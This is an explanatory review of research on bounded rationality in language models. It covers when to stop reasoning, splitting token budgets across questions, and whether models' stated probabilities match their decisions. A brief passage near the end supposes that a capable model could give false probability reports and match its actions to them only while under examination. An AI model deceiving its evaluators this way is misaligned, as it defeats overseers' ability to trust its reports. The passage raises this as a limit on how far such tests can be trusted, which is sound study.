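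An agent can't simply take its credences from a logical inductor and maximize expected utility, because it would need to know what would happen if it took an action that it can perhaps prove it will not take. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and an option that yields 1 only if the agent's own program, facing this very choice, would take the 0.5. An agent that knew everything its program entailed would know its choice in advance and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. Making the agent act at random now and then would avoid the problem, but they don't think rationality should require that. Their own agent learns from the rewards it actually gets, and it learns to take the 0.5.

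The theory can also cover the decision to think. One of the controller's options could be to analyse the measurements and then act on the result, with the reward reduced to account for the analysis. A hypothesis would keep its promise if it recommended this option after every alarm and promised slightly less reward than the option earns on average. The controller would eventually do at least as well as promised, without needing a credence in the result of any particular analysis. But the guarantee again holds only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues deny that any theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.

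### Training language models to stop

Engineers teach language models when to stop in a similar way, from records of when further reasoning has helped. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Engineers measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model produces one at a time. Each token takes time and money.

Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, apply the value of computation almost directly. They reward a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus *λ* for every token of reasoning. With *λ* at 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. The value of a partly finished line of reasoning is the larger of

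- the chance of being right if the model answers now, and
- the expected value after the next step, minus *λ* for each token in that step.

Because the value after the next step includes everything the model might do later, this avoids the one-step rule's habit of stopping too early.

Most earlier methods instead stop a model once its confidence passes a fixed threshold. Suppose that two pieces of reasoning each have a 60% chance of leading to the right answer. Another 500 tokens would raise this to 90% for one of them, but would not help the other, which is repeating itself. If *λ* is 0.0001, the penalty for those tokens is 0.05, less than the gain of 0.3, so the model should continue the first and stop the second. No threshold can separate them, because their confidence is the same. Ehab and colleagues prove that even the best threshold can do worse than the best stopping policy by an arbitrarily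 large factor.

They trained their policy by interrupting models' solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems after every paragraph, asking for an immediate answer and marking it. A small addition to the model then learned from these marks when to stop. It shortened the reasoning of three models by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy, and it helped even a model that other researchers had already trained to be brief.

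*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that the length of reasoning matters mainly for questions a model can partly solve, those it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. A harder question therefore does not always merit more reasoning. One would expect this from the value of computation, since more thought cannot improve an answer that is already right and is wasted on a question the model will never solve. A training method based on this finding raised accuracy by up to 4% while cutting the length of reasoning by 37%.

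Deciding at the outset takes less computation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, train only a model's first token, which determines whether it reasons at all, and need about 2% of the computing power that earlier training methods used. The small model in *Learning When to Think* (2026) similarly uses its first token to pick one of three modes of reasoning. The drawback is that the choice cannot depend on how the reasoning turns out.

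Other researchers train models to stop when more reasoning would no longer change the result. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, compare the action an agent would take partway through its reasoning with the one it takes at the end. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, their method cut the reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B by 42% with similar success. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to stop once its answer has stopped changing, even if an earlier answer was correct. Both methods save time without requiring anyone to know the right answers. But they use the result of the full reasoning as their standard, so they can't teach a model to stop before it changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

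### Sharing a budget between questions

All these methods treat one question at a time. When several questions share a budget, continuing with one means giving up whatever the agent could have achieved on the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this by giving seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each model could see every question and its point value, had a single token allowance for the whole exam, and could work in any order.

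The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's place in the exam and when a model worked on it. The table shows how the number of tokens a model spent on a question correlated with three features of the question.

| Questions in the exam | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
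| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

As the exams grew longer, the share of questions that the five smaller, openly available models seriously attempted fell from 80% to 40%. In the 20-question exams, they spent no tokens on about half of the questions. The other two models, versions of DeepSeek-V4, attempted even fewer. Prompting the models to plan their time spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions.

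Answering questions in order is not always a mistake, since a question's difficulty may not be clear until a model tries it. But that doesn't justify ignoring the points. Fan and colleagues assigned each question between 1 and 15 points at random, and it takes almost no reasoning to put a 15-point question before a 1-point one. The researchers also suggest that models respond to difficulty only after starting a problem. If models had planned to spend more time on hard questions, they would be expected to keep doing so when the budget got tighter, but the link between difficulty and effort weakened. The seven models tested did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, which may budget better.

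### Measuring whether longer reasoning helps

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, report that longer reasoning is often uncorrelated with correctness and sometimes reduces it. They argue that models implicitly know when to stop, but that the usual way of generating text hides this ability. Their evidence is that a different way of generating text made models more accurate and more efficient.

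The correlation between long reasoning and wrong answers is harder to interpret on its own, because hard questions tend to produce both. Long reasoning could therefore look useless even if it helped with every question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) adds that an agent has to judge the value of continuing before it knows the outcome, so a long attempt that fails may still have been worth making. It proposes giving the same model the same question with randomly chosen computation budgets. If accuracy rose with the budget, the extra computation would be useful on average.

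Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, directly varied the limit on reasoning tokens for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their measure, rational value risk, is the expected utility of an ideal way of answering minus that of the model's own. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the risk for Tülu-3-8B fell from 0.858 with no reasoning to 0.152 with 256 tokens, and then only to 0.123 with 2,048. On the harder MATH problems, it fell from 0.844 to 0.311, mostly within the first 512 tokens. On recent competition problems, longer reasoning made little difference to the risk for any of the three models.

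Diminishing returns alone do not show where to stop, because the answer also depends on how much each extra token counts against the gain. Raising the limit from 256 tokens to 2,048 on GSM8K improved Tülu's score by 0.029. Suppose Tülu used all 1,792 extra tokens. If each one took 0.00001 off the score, the total deduction would be 0.018, and the extra tokens would be worth using. If each took off ten times as much, the deduction would be 0.18, and Tülu should have stopped at 256 tokens or earlier.

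Qian and He take their results as evidence that models reason irrationally even when training has given them the right values. For example, three successive stages of training reduced Tülu's rational value risk on GSM8K from 0.412 to 0.142 and then to 0.139, but not to 0. Their formal definition of the ideal uses the best strategy that any setting of the model's parameters could produce. But in the experiments on mathematics and code, they set the ideal's expected utility to 1 because every problem has a correct solution. Rational value risk then equals the proportion of wrong answers, so it counts inability as irrationality. On the competition problems, the risk was 0.997 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.431 for GPT-5.5, but nobody has shown that a model of Llama's size could solve them all with any parameters. If it couldn't, even a bounded-optimal program for its hardware would look deeply irrational.

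For conversation, where there is no correct answer, Qian and He used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the ideal. The result then depended on which model was the judge. On one set of prompts, Qwen2.5-72B's rational value risk was about 0 when it judged the answers itself and 0.079 when another model did.

Some of their other results are better evidence of irrationality, because they compare a model with itself. Llama-3.1-8B's figure fell from 0.451 to 0.212 when it took a vote among 32 of its own answers to each MATH problem instead of 2. The model produced all the answers itself, so the difference cannot be due to inability. A better procedure was available to the model, but whether rationality required using it depends on whether the gain was worth sixteen times as much computation.

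## Testing belief and choice separately in language models

Qian and He's measure of irrationality counts wrong answers, which can come from a bad belief or a bad choice. Suppose two controllers keep the pump running after an alarm, when stopping it would have been better, and each has a regret of 5.4. The first reports a probability of 0.15 that the pump is faulty. This is below the decision threshold of 0.2, so its choice is correct given its report. The second reports 0.31, having judged the evidence almost perfectly, but then takes the wrong action. Training in reading sensors would help only the first controller.

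### Dividing regret into two parts

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turn this comparison into a measurement. They ask a model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. They know what probability the evidence supports and tell the model the cost of each mistake. They can therefore work out the best action, and also the belief-implied action, which would be best if the model's reported probability were correct. Total regret is then the sum of two terms:

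- Belief loss is the expected cost of the belief-implied action minus that of the best action.
- The optimization residual is the expected cost of the action the model took minus that of the belief-implied action.

Both terms use the probability that the evidence supports, not the one the model reported. Here are four controllers after an alarm.

| Reported probability of a fault | Action | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
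|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Run | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.31 | Run | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.15 | Stop | 5.4 | −5.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residual can be negative, as with the controller that reports 0.15 but stops the pump. Either two errors cancelled out or the controller acted on a better belief than the one it reported. The controller that reports 0.8 has no belief loss, because its error does not change which action is best at this threshold. To catch such errors, Sun and colleagues repeat each decision with nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They also divide every regret by the largest loss possible in the problem, which is 40 for the pump, so a regret of 5.4 becomes 0.13.

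### Reasoning models and harder evidence

In the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, a model sees a table of past cases, each with an outcome and up to five yes-or-no features, and has to judge a new case. They tested ten models, most of them at more than one level of reasoning. When the cases had one feature or none, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had zero regret at every threshold, as did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. The table gives some of the results for five features.

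| | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret | Total regret, scored by exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.026 | −0.010 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium reasoning | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
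| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.093 | 0.113 |

For the models that reasoned, most of the regret came from their beliefs. Switching reasoning off made their choices worse. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 reported probabilities that were about as good as before, but its optimization residual was almost four times as large.

A positive residual may mean that the model has trouble comparing expected costs, or that it bases its decision on a different belief from the one it reports. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the better action. Without reasoning, it did so 87% to 90% of the time, so it has some trouble with the comparison itself.

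An agent whose decisions all come from a single credence should switch from acting to not acting as the threshold rises, and never switch back. With five features, GPT-5.5 passed this check in every case with medium reasoning and in 84% of cases without reasoning. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning passed in 45%.

The reasoning models' belief loss is less serious than it looks. In this benchmark, the chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features a case has, so the correct method pools all past cases with the same number. The prompt does not state this, so a model could reasonably use only the past cases whose features exactly match the new case. The last column of the table shows the same answers scored by the frequency of positive outcomes among those exact matches. By that standard, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made almost no consequential errors.

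Exact matches alone are weak evidence because a new case with two of the five features has only about five of them among the 300 past cases. A careful statistician would also give some weight to similar cases. How much weight depends on prior beliefs about how the features work, which the problem doesn't specify. The strongest models seem to have made a questionable assumption about this and then calculated correctly from it.

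### Training one component at a time

If belief and choice were one skill, improving either should improve the other. Sun and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, with four kinds of reward. One version received a larger reward for reporting a probability closer to the correct one, and another for choosing an action with less regret. A third was trained on both tasks separately. The fourth reported a probability and was then rewarded, in the same conversation, for choosing the action its report implied.

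They did this for hail forecasts, clinical notes and tables like those in the benchmark. The hail results show the pattern most clearly. Each number is the change from the untrained model, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Training on hail forecasts | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret | Total regret when the model reports a probability first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
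| Decisions only | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, separately | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Belief, then matching decision | −0.136 | +0.128 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on beliefs made the reported probabilities much more accurate but barely improved decisions in a separate conversation. The residual rose because the reports now implied better actions while the model acted much as before. When the model could see its own report while deciding, most of the improvement carried over to its decisions. The version that learned to match its decisions to its reports gained almost nothing when it couldn't see a report, because it had learned to use a written number rather than to recover the same judgement in a new conversation.

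Training on decisions alone reduced total regret more than any other method but hardly improved the reported probabilities. After this training, the model's hail decisions agreed with its reported probabilities less often than before. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned to go directly from evidence to action without forming a belief that it could report.

The phrase "without forming a belief" may be too strong. Nayebi's result about bets implies that an agent that chooses well across many thresholds must act as if its credence were accurate. The training certainly bypassed the model's reports, but it may have improved a belief that the reports do not express.

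Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern, and Qwen's improvements from training carried over to thresholds it had not been trained on. Both models are small and the training was short, so the results do not show how the components would develop in a much larger model. They do show that a better score on decisions is not evidence of better reported probabilities, or vice versa.

### Bets against one's own forecasts

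Sun and colleagues can measure belief loss only because they know the correct probability. Researchers usually don't know it outside a benchmark, but they can still check whether a model's actions fit the probabilities it reports.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested belief and choice separately in seven models, the most capable being GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first test, a model has $100 and can bet on a fair coin in a market that puts the probability of heads at 0.25. It should bet everything on heads if its utility is proportional to money, and a third of its money if its utility is logarithmic. GPT-4o and both versions of Gemini 2.5 got every such bet exactly right.

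The researchers then used real forecasting questions, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They asked each model for its probability, showed it the market's, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast in more than 79% of cases, and the two GPT models bet against their own forecasts more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimal bet than not betting would have been.

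The market's probability is evidence, so a sensible model might move its credence towards it before betting. That would explain timid bets but not bets in the wrong direction. A model that forecasts 0.8 when the market's probability is 0.6 might settle on 0.7, and it should still bet that the event will happen. Models might bet in the wrong direction because they confuse what is likely with what is underpriced. If a model's forecast is 0.7 and the market's is 0.9, the event is likely but the better bet is against it. Pal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the stronger models avoided the confusion in the coin tosses, where the probability was obvious.

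Two other experiments gave milder results. In one, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and it was almost absent in some of the small models. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should be more willing to change its answer when it is less sure of it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

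Models that forecast well did not always act consistently with their forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. Across these experiments, a model's calibration was only weakly correlated with how well its actions fitted its forecasts (0.17 on average). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap when models could decline to answer. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to show when they should decline, but they mostly kept answering even when the penalty for errors was high.

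### Contracts and overconfidence

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, judged models' choices much more favourably and their beliefs less favourably. They offered models nine contracts in turn, each to write a short program. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Before each contract, the model stated how likely it was to succeed and whether it accepted. The researchers picked the tasks so that each model could do half of them.

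Every model, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, was overconfident. The average forecast of success stayed above 50% even after repeated failures in the same conversation. Reasoning was switched off so that the models could not solve the task before making a forecast. In a separate experiment on longer programming tasks, models with reasoning predicted their success no better than those without it, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

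The decisions nevertheless fitted the forecasts. For each amount of money that a model had so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold such that the model accepted when its forecast was above it and declined when it was below. A single threshold for each amount predicted nearly all of the decisions. The thresholds also reveal the model's utility for money, because at its threshold *p* an agent with *w* dollars is indifferent:

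*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

If a model that has no money so far accepts a bet only when its forecast is above 0.7, it must weigh losing a dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this way.

Barkan and colleagues call these decisions approximately rational, but their standard is lenient. The models were instructed to maximize profit, which always requires a threshold of 0.5. They acted as if they had a different goal, and the researchers judged their decisions against whichever utilities fit best. A model that accepts almost everything also passes easily, because a very low threshold predicts nearly all its decisions.

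Caution sometimes offset some of the overconfidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts fell only a little as it gained experience, but it came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Judged by profit, its beliefs were too optimistic and its threshold for accepting a contract was too high, and the two errors partly cancelled. Its real credence may instead have fallen further than its reports, which would also fit its decisions.

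### Tests that assume no goal

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for tests that work whatever the model's utilities are. The tests allow for agents that choose partly at random, as long as they are more likely to choose better actions. If such an agent acts on the probability it reports, two things follow.

The agent's reported probability must reflect all the information it has that bears on the decision. Suppose a controller reports a 0.3 probability of a fault for each of 100 pumps, then stops 50 and runs the rest. If the stopped pumps are faulty more often than the others, the controller had information that its reports left out. As the reported probability of an event rises, any change in the agent's actions must also be towards those that are better when the event occurs. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are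 all that anyone can test from outside without assuming a utility function. If both hold, some nearly rational agent with exactly the reported beliefs would behave the same way.

They applied the tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using the same kinds of medical cases as in their work on inferred preferences. GPT-5 ran with both minimal and high reasoning, so four model setups were tested on four medical conditions, giving 16 combinations. In all 16, the decisions contained information about the patient's illness that the reported probability did not, though usually only a small amount. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama. Actions moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations. In six others, the evidence could not rule out that they did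 not move. Only Llama's decisions about children with fever clearly moved the wrong way.

A model can fail the information test by a small margin without hiding or ignoring its beliefs. An honest agent that rounds the probabilities it reports would fail, because its decisions would still reflect the digits it dropped. An agent whose answers vary a little each time would also fail, since the report and the decision came from separate conversations.

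Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each answer as a noisy sign of one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. In 16 questions about each case, they ask the model for a probability once, a rating or range twice, and a decision 13 times. Twelve of the decisions are four problems, each posed in three forms. For example, they tell the model to act if the probability is above one third, tell it that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that gains 2 if the event occurs and loses 1 if it doesn't. An agent that maximizes expected utility, and values money in proportion to its amount, would make the same choice in all three.

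The model had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science survey would produce a higher average response. Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. They required only that a higher belief make the model more likely to act.

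For the most capable of the nine models Smolin and Wilder tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, one hidden number was enough to predict most of the rest. Given two cases with different answers, the prediction ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate for question forms and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the method. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models, such as Gemma 3 4B, were much harder to predict.

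This is good evidence that the stronger models' answers about a case express a common judgement. It is weaker evidence that they choose well, because the main analysis estimates each question's threshold from the model's own answers. A model told to act when its degree of belief was above 0.2 would still be predictable if it acted only above 0.6. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the estimated thresholds with the instructed ones. GPT-5.6 Terra followed its instructions most closely. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the problem was worded as a bet.

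### Contradictions within one response

Small models matter because they can run on a hospital's or company's own computers. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested six of them in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), using three versions of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, none with more than 12 billion parameters. Each case described a person or situation in a few sentences and asked the model to act or hold back. In one, a student has passed none of their first-year courses. Unnecessary academic support counts as a loss of 100, and failing to step in before the student drops out counts as a loss of 1,000, so the model should offer support if its credence that the student will drop out is above 0.091.

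The models reported a probability and a decision in the same response. When they had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave. Larger models did hardly any better. Mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted the models' probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 from those they gave when they saw only the evidence, after allowing for random variation. Costs are not evidence about whether a student will drop out, so this shift is an epistemic error that a test of decisions alone would miss.

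Reasoning step by step greatly reduced contradictions in the three best models, to between 5% and 8%. The others still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to give, for each case, the probability they had previously given from the evidence alone and the best action for that probability. This taught the models how to use their beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. One version learned from answers alone and the other from worked calculations.

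Both versions improved. The version trained on bare answers kept its probabilities much steadier, with shifts of only 0.02 to 0.12, while the three best models trained on worked calculations contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions on familiar kinds of problem. The models applied what they had learned about choosing well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When the researchers left a whole family of presentations out of the training, such as bets and trades, the version trained on bare answers still contradicted itself in 16% to 43% of those decisions. Three of the models trained on worked calculations did worse on such problems than they had with step-by-step prompting before training, so they seem to have learned the familiar layouts better than the general rule.

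The researchers also removed one or both of the costs from half the problems. The student's case, for instance, gave the time that the support would take instead of the cost of unnecessary support. The model had to identify what was missing and decline to decide.

| | Correctly identified which costs were missing, if any |
|---|---|
| Before training, answering directly | 11–43% |
| Before training, with reasoning or an example | at most 87% |
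| Trained on bare answers | 85–99.7% |

The trained models reliably detected missing costs, but when no costs were missing, they still misapplied them in 12% to 27% of decisions. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two specialists. The first checks whether the costs are complete and, if they are, passes the problem to the second, which makes the decision. For five of the six models, this pair did better than either kind of training alone, handling 88% to 99% of all problems correctly from start to finish.

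Expected utility theory sometimes recommends deciding even when a cost is unknown, because an agent can average over the possible costs, weighted by its credences. If the student is almost certain to drop out, offering support is best for nearly any plausible cost. But a model deciding for someone else would be guessing at that person's priorities when it could ask. Noticing that the cost is missing is useful either way, because an agent that overlooks this will neither ask nor make a considered guess.

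### Why the findings differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether language models act on their beliefs. Much of the disagreement comes from what they tested and how.

| | Most capable models tested | Belief and choice requested | Standard for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separately | Correct side of a bet, or more caution when less sure |
| Barkan and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | In one response | Any consistent threshold |
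| Yamin and colleagues, February 2026 | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 | Separately | Any utilities |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra | Separately | One belief predicts all answers |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separately | Lowest expected cost |
| Yamin and colleagues, October 2026 | Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 9B | In one response | Lowest expected cost |

The results depend most on the strength of the model. Models released in 2024 and 2025 made the reversed bets, and models small enough to run on one computer contradicted themselves within a single response. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did far better on stricter or broader tests. The earlier failures are therefore poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which none of these studies included.

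The comparison of GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning is the clearest evidence of reasoning's effect, because the model is otherwise the same. Reasoning mainly improved how well the model turned its beliefs into actions. A model that must answer at once has to estimate a probability, work out a threshold and compare the two before it has written anything down.

Having a model report its belief just before it decides can improve the decision. In the experiments with Qwen3-8B, keeping the reported probability in the conversation lowered the untrained model's regret without changing its belief loss. Pal and colleagues found that asking small models to add a confidence figure to their answers made them more consistent when a user challenged them. This effect may partly explain the consistency of the contract decisions, since each model wrote its forecast immediately before accepting or declining.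 Models might be less consistent if they made the same decisions without first stating a forecast.

The standards differ too. Acting more readily as credence rises is easier than acting at exactly the right threshold, and a model can do the first without the second. Smolin and Wilder found this in weaker models. A model could therefore look rational in Barkan and colleagues' test but irrational in one with fixed costs.

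### Whether a reported probability is a belief

All these tests begin with a number that the model writes when asked. Sun and colleagues say they do not assume that this number is the model's true belief. If a model with accurate beliefs gave a misleading report, the decomposition would count the misreport as belief loss and would count a good decision based on the unreported belief as a negative residual. The total regret would still be correct, but the split between belief and choice would be wrong.

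Measures of a model's confidence may not capture what it believes. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. Different ways of measuring confidence also disagree. Pal and colleagues compared asking the model for a number, asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, and reading the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Stated numbers were much better calibrated than next-word probabilities but matched the models' actions less well. Repeated answers were the best calibrated and matched the actions best. If all three methods measured the same belief, a model's actions should match them about equally well, apart from measurement error.

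Promising a model a reward for accuracy does not guarantee that the probabilities it reports match its beliefs. Sun and colleagues told models that their probabilities would receive a squared-error score, but the models had nothing at stake. In the medical tests of February 2026, mentioning such a score changed the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 no more than repeating the question did. It changed Llama 4 Scout's reports considerably, which is a reason to trust that model's reports less.

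Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief. It should be accurate on subjects where the model should have accurate information, coherent across related and reworded claims, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in deciding what to do. Each standard is a matter of degree, and no single one is enough. In earlier work, they examined probes, which are programs that classify sentences as true or false from a model's internal activity. The probes were more than 80% accurate, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had been detecting some other property that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

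The four standards apply to internal representations, but they are also a useful check on reports. Tests of whether a model's actions follow from its reports concern the standard of use, and the strongest models' reports do well on it. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the single probability that the best models reported predicted their other answers over 90% as well as all their remaining answers together did. Reports do worse on coherence. In the February 2026 tests, a model's probability of illness should have matched the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning a further fact. The models usually missed that average by much more than a simple statistical program did, and the models whose decisions best fitted their reports were not reliably closer to it.

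A sufficiently capable model could pass every test of use and still be deceptive, by reporting false probabilities and acting to match them whenever it was under examination. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe a pass as a failure to refute the model's report rather than proof of it.

A model may also not have a single belief about a case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had just written. A model can therefore form its belief while it reasons, and may form different beliefs in different conversations, so a probability from one conversation is an imperfect guide to the belief behind a decision in another, even if the model is honest in both.

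On one philosophical view, which Smolin and Wilder describe without endorsing, a system has certain beliefs if and only if assuming that it is rational and holds them predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Terra has beliefs about kidney disease, and Gemma 3 4B has them to a much lesser degree. Someone who thinks belief requires more, such as understanding or consciousness, can accept all the experimental results and still deny that these models have beliefs. The weaker sense is enough for judging how an agent handles information. But whether a reported probability counts as a belief even in this sense has to be tested for each model and kind of task, and a researcher who wants to know what a model believed when it acted should ask in the same conversation, after the reasoning that led to the action.
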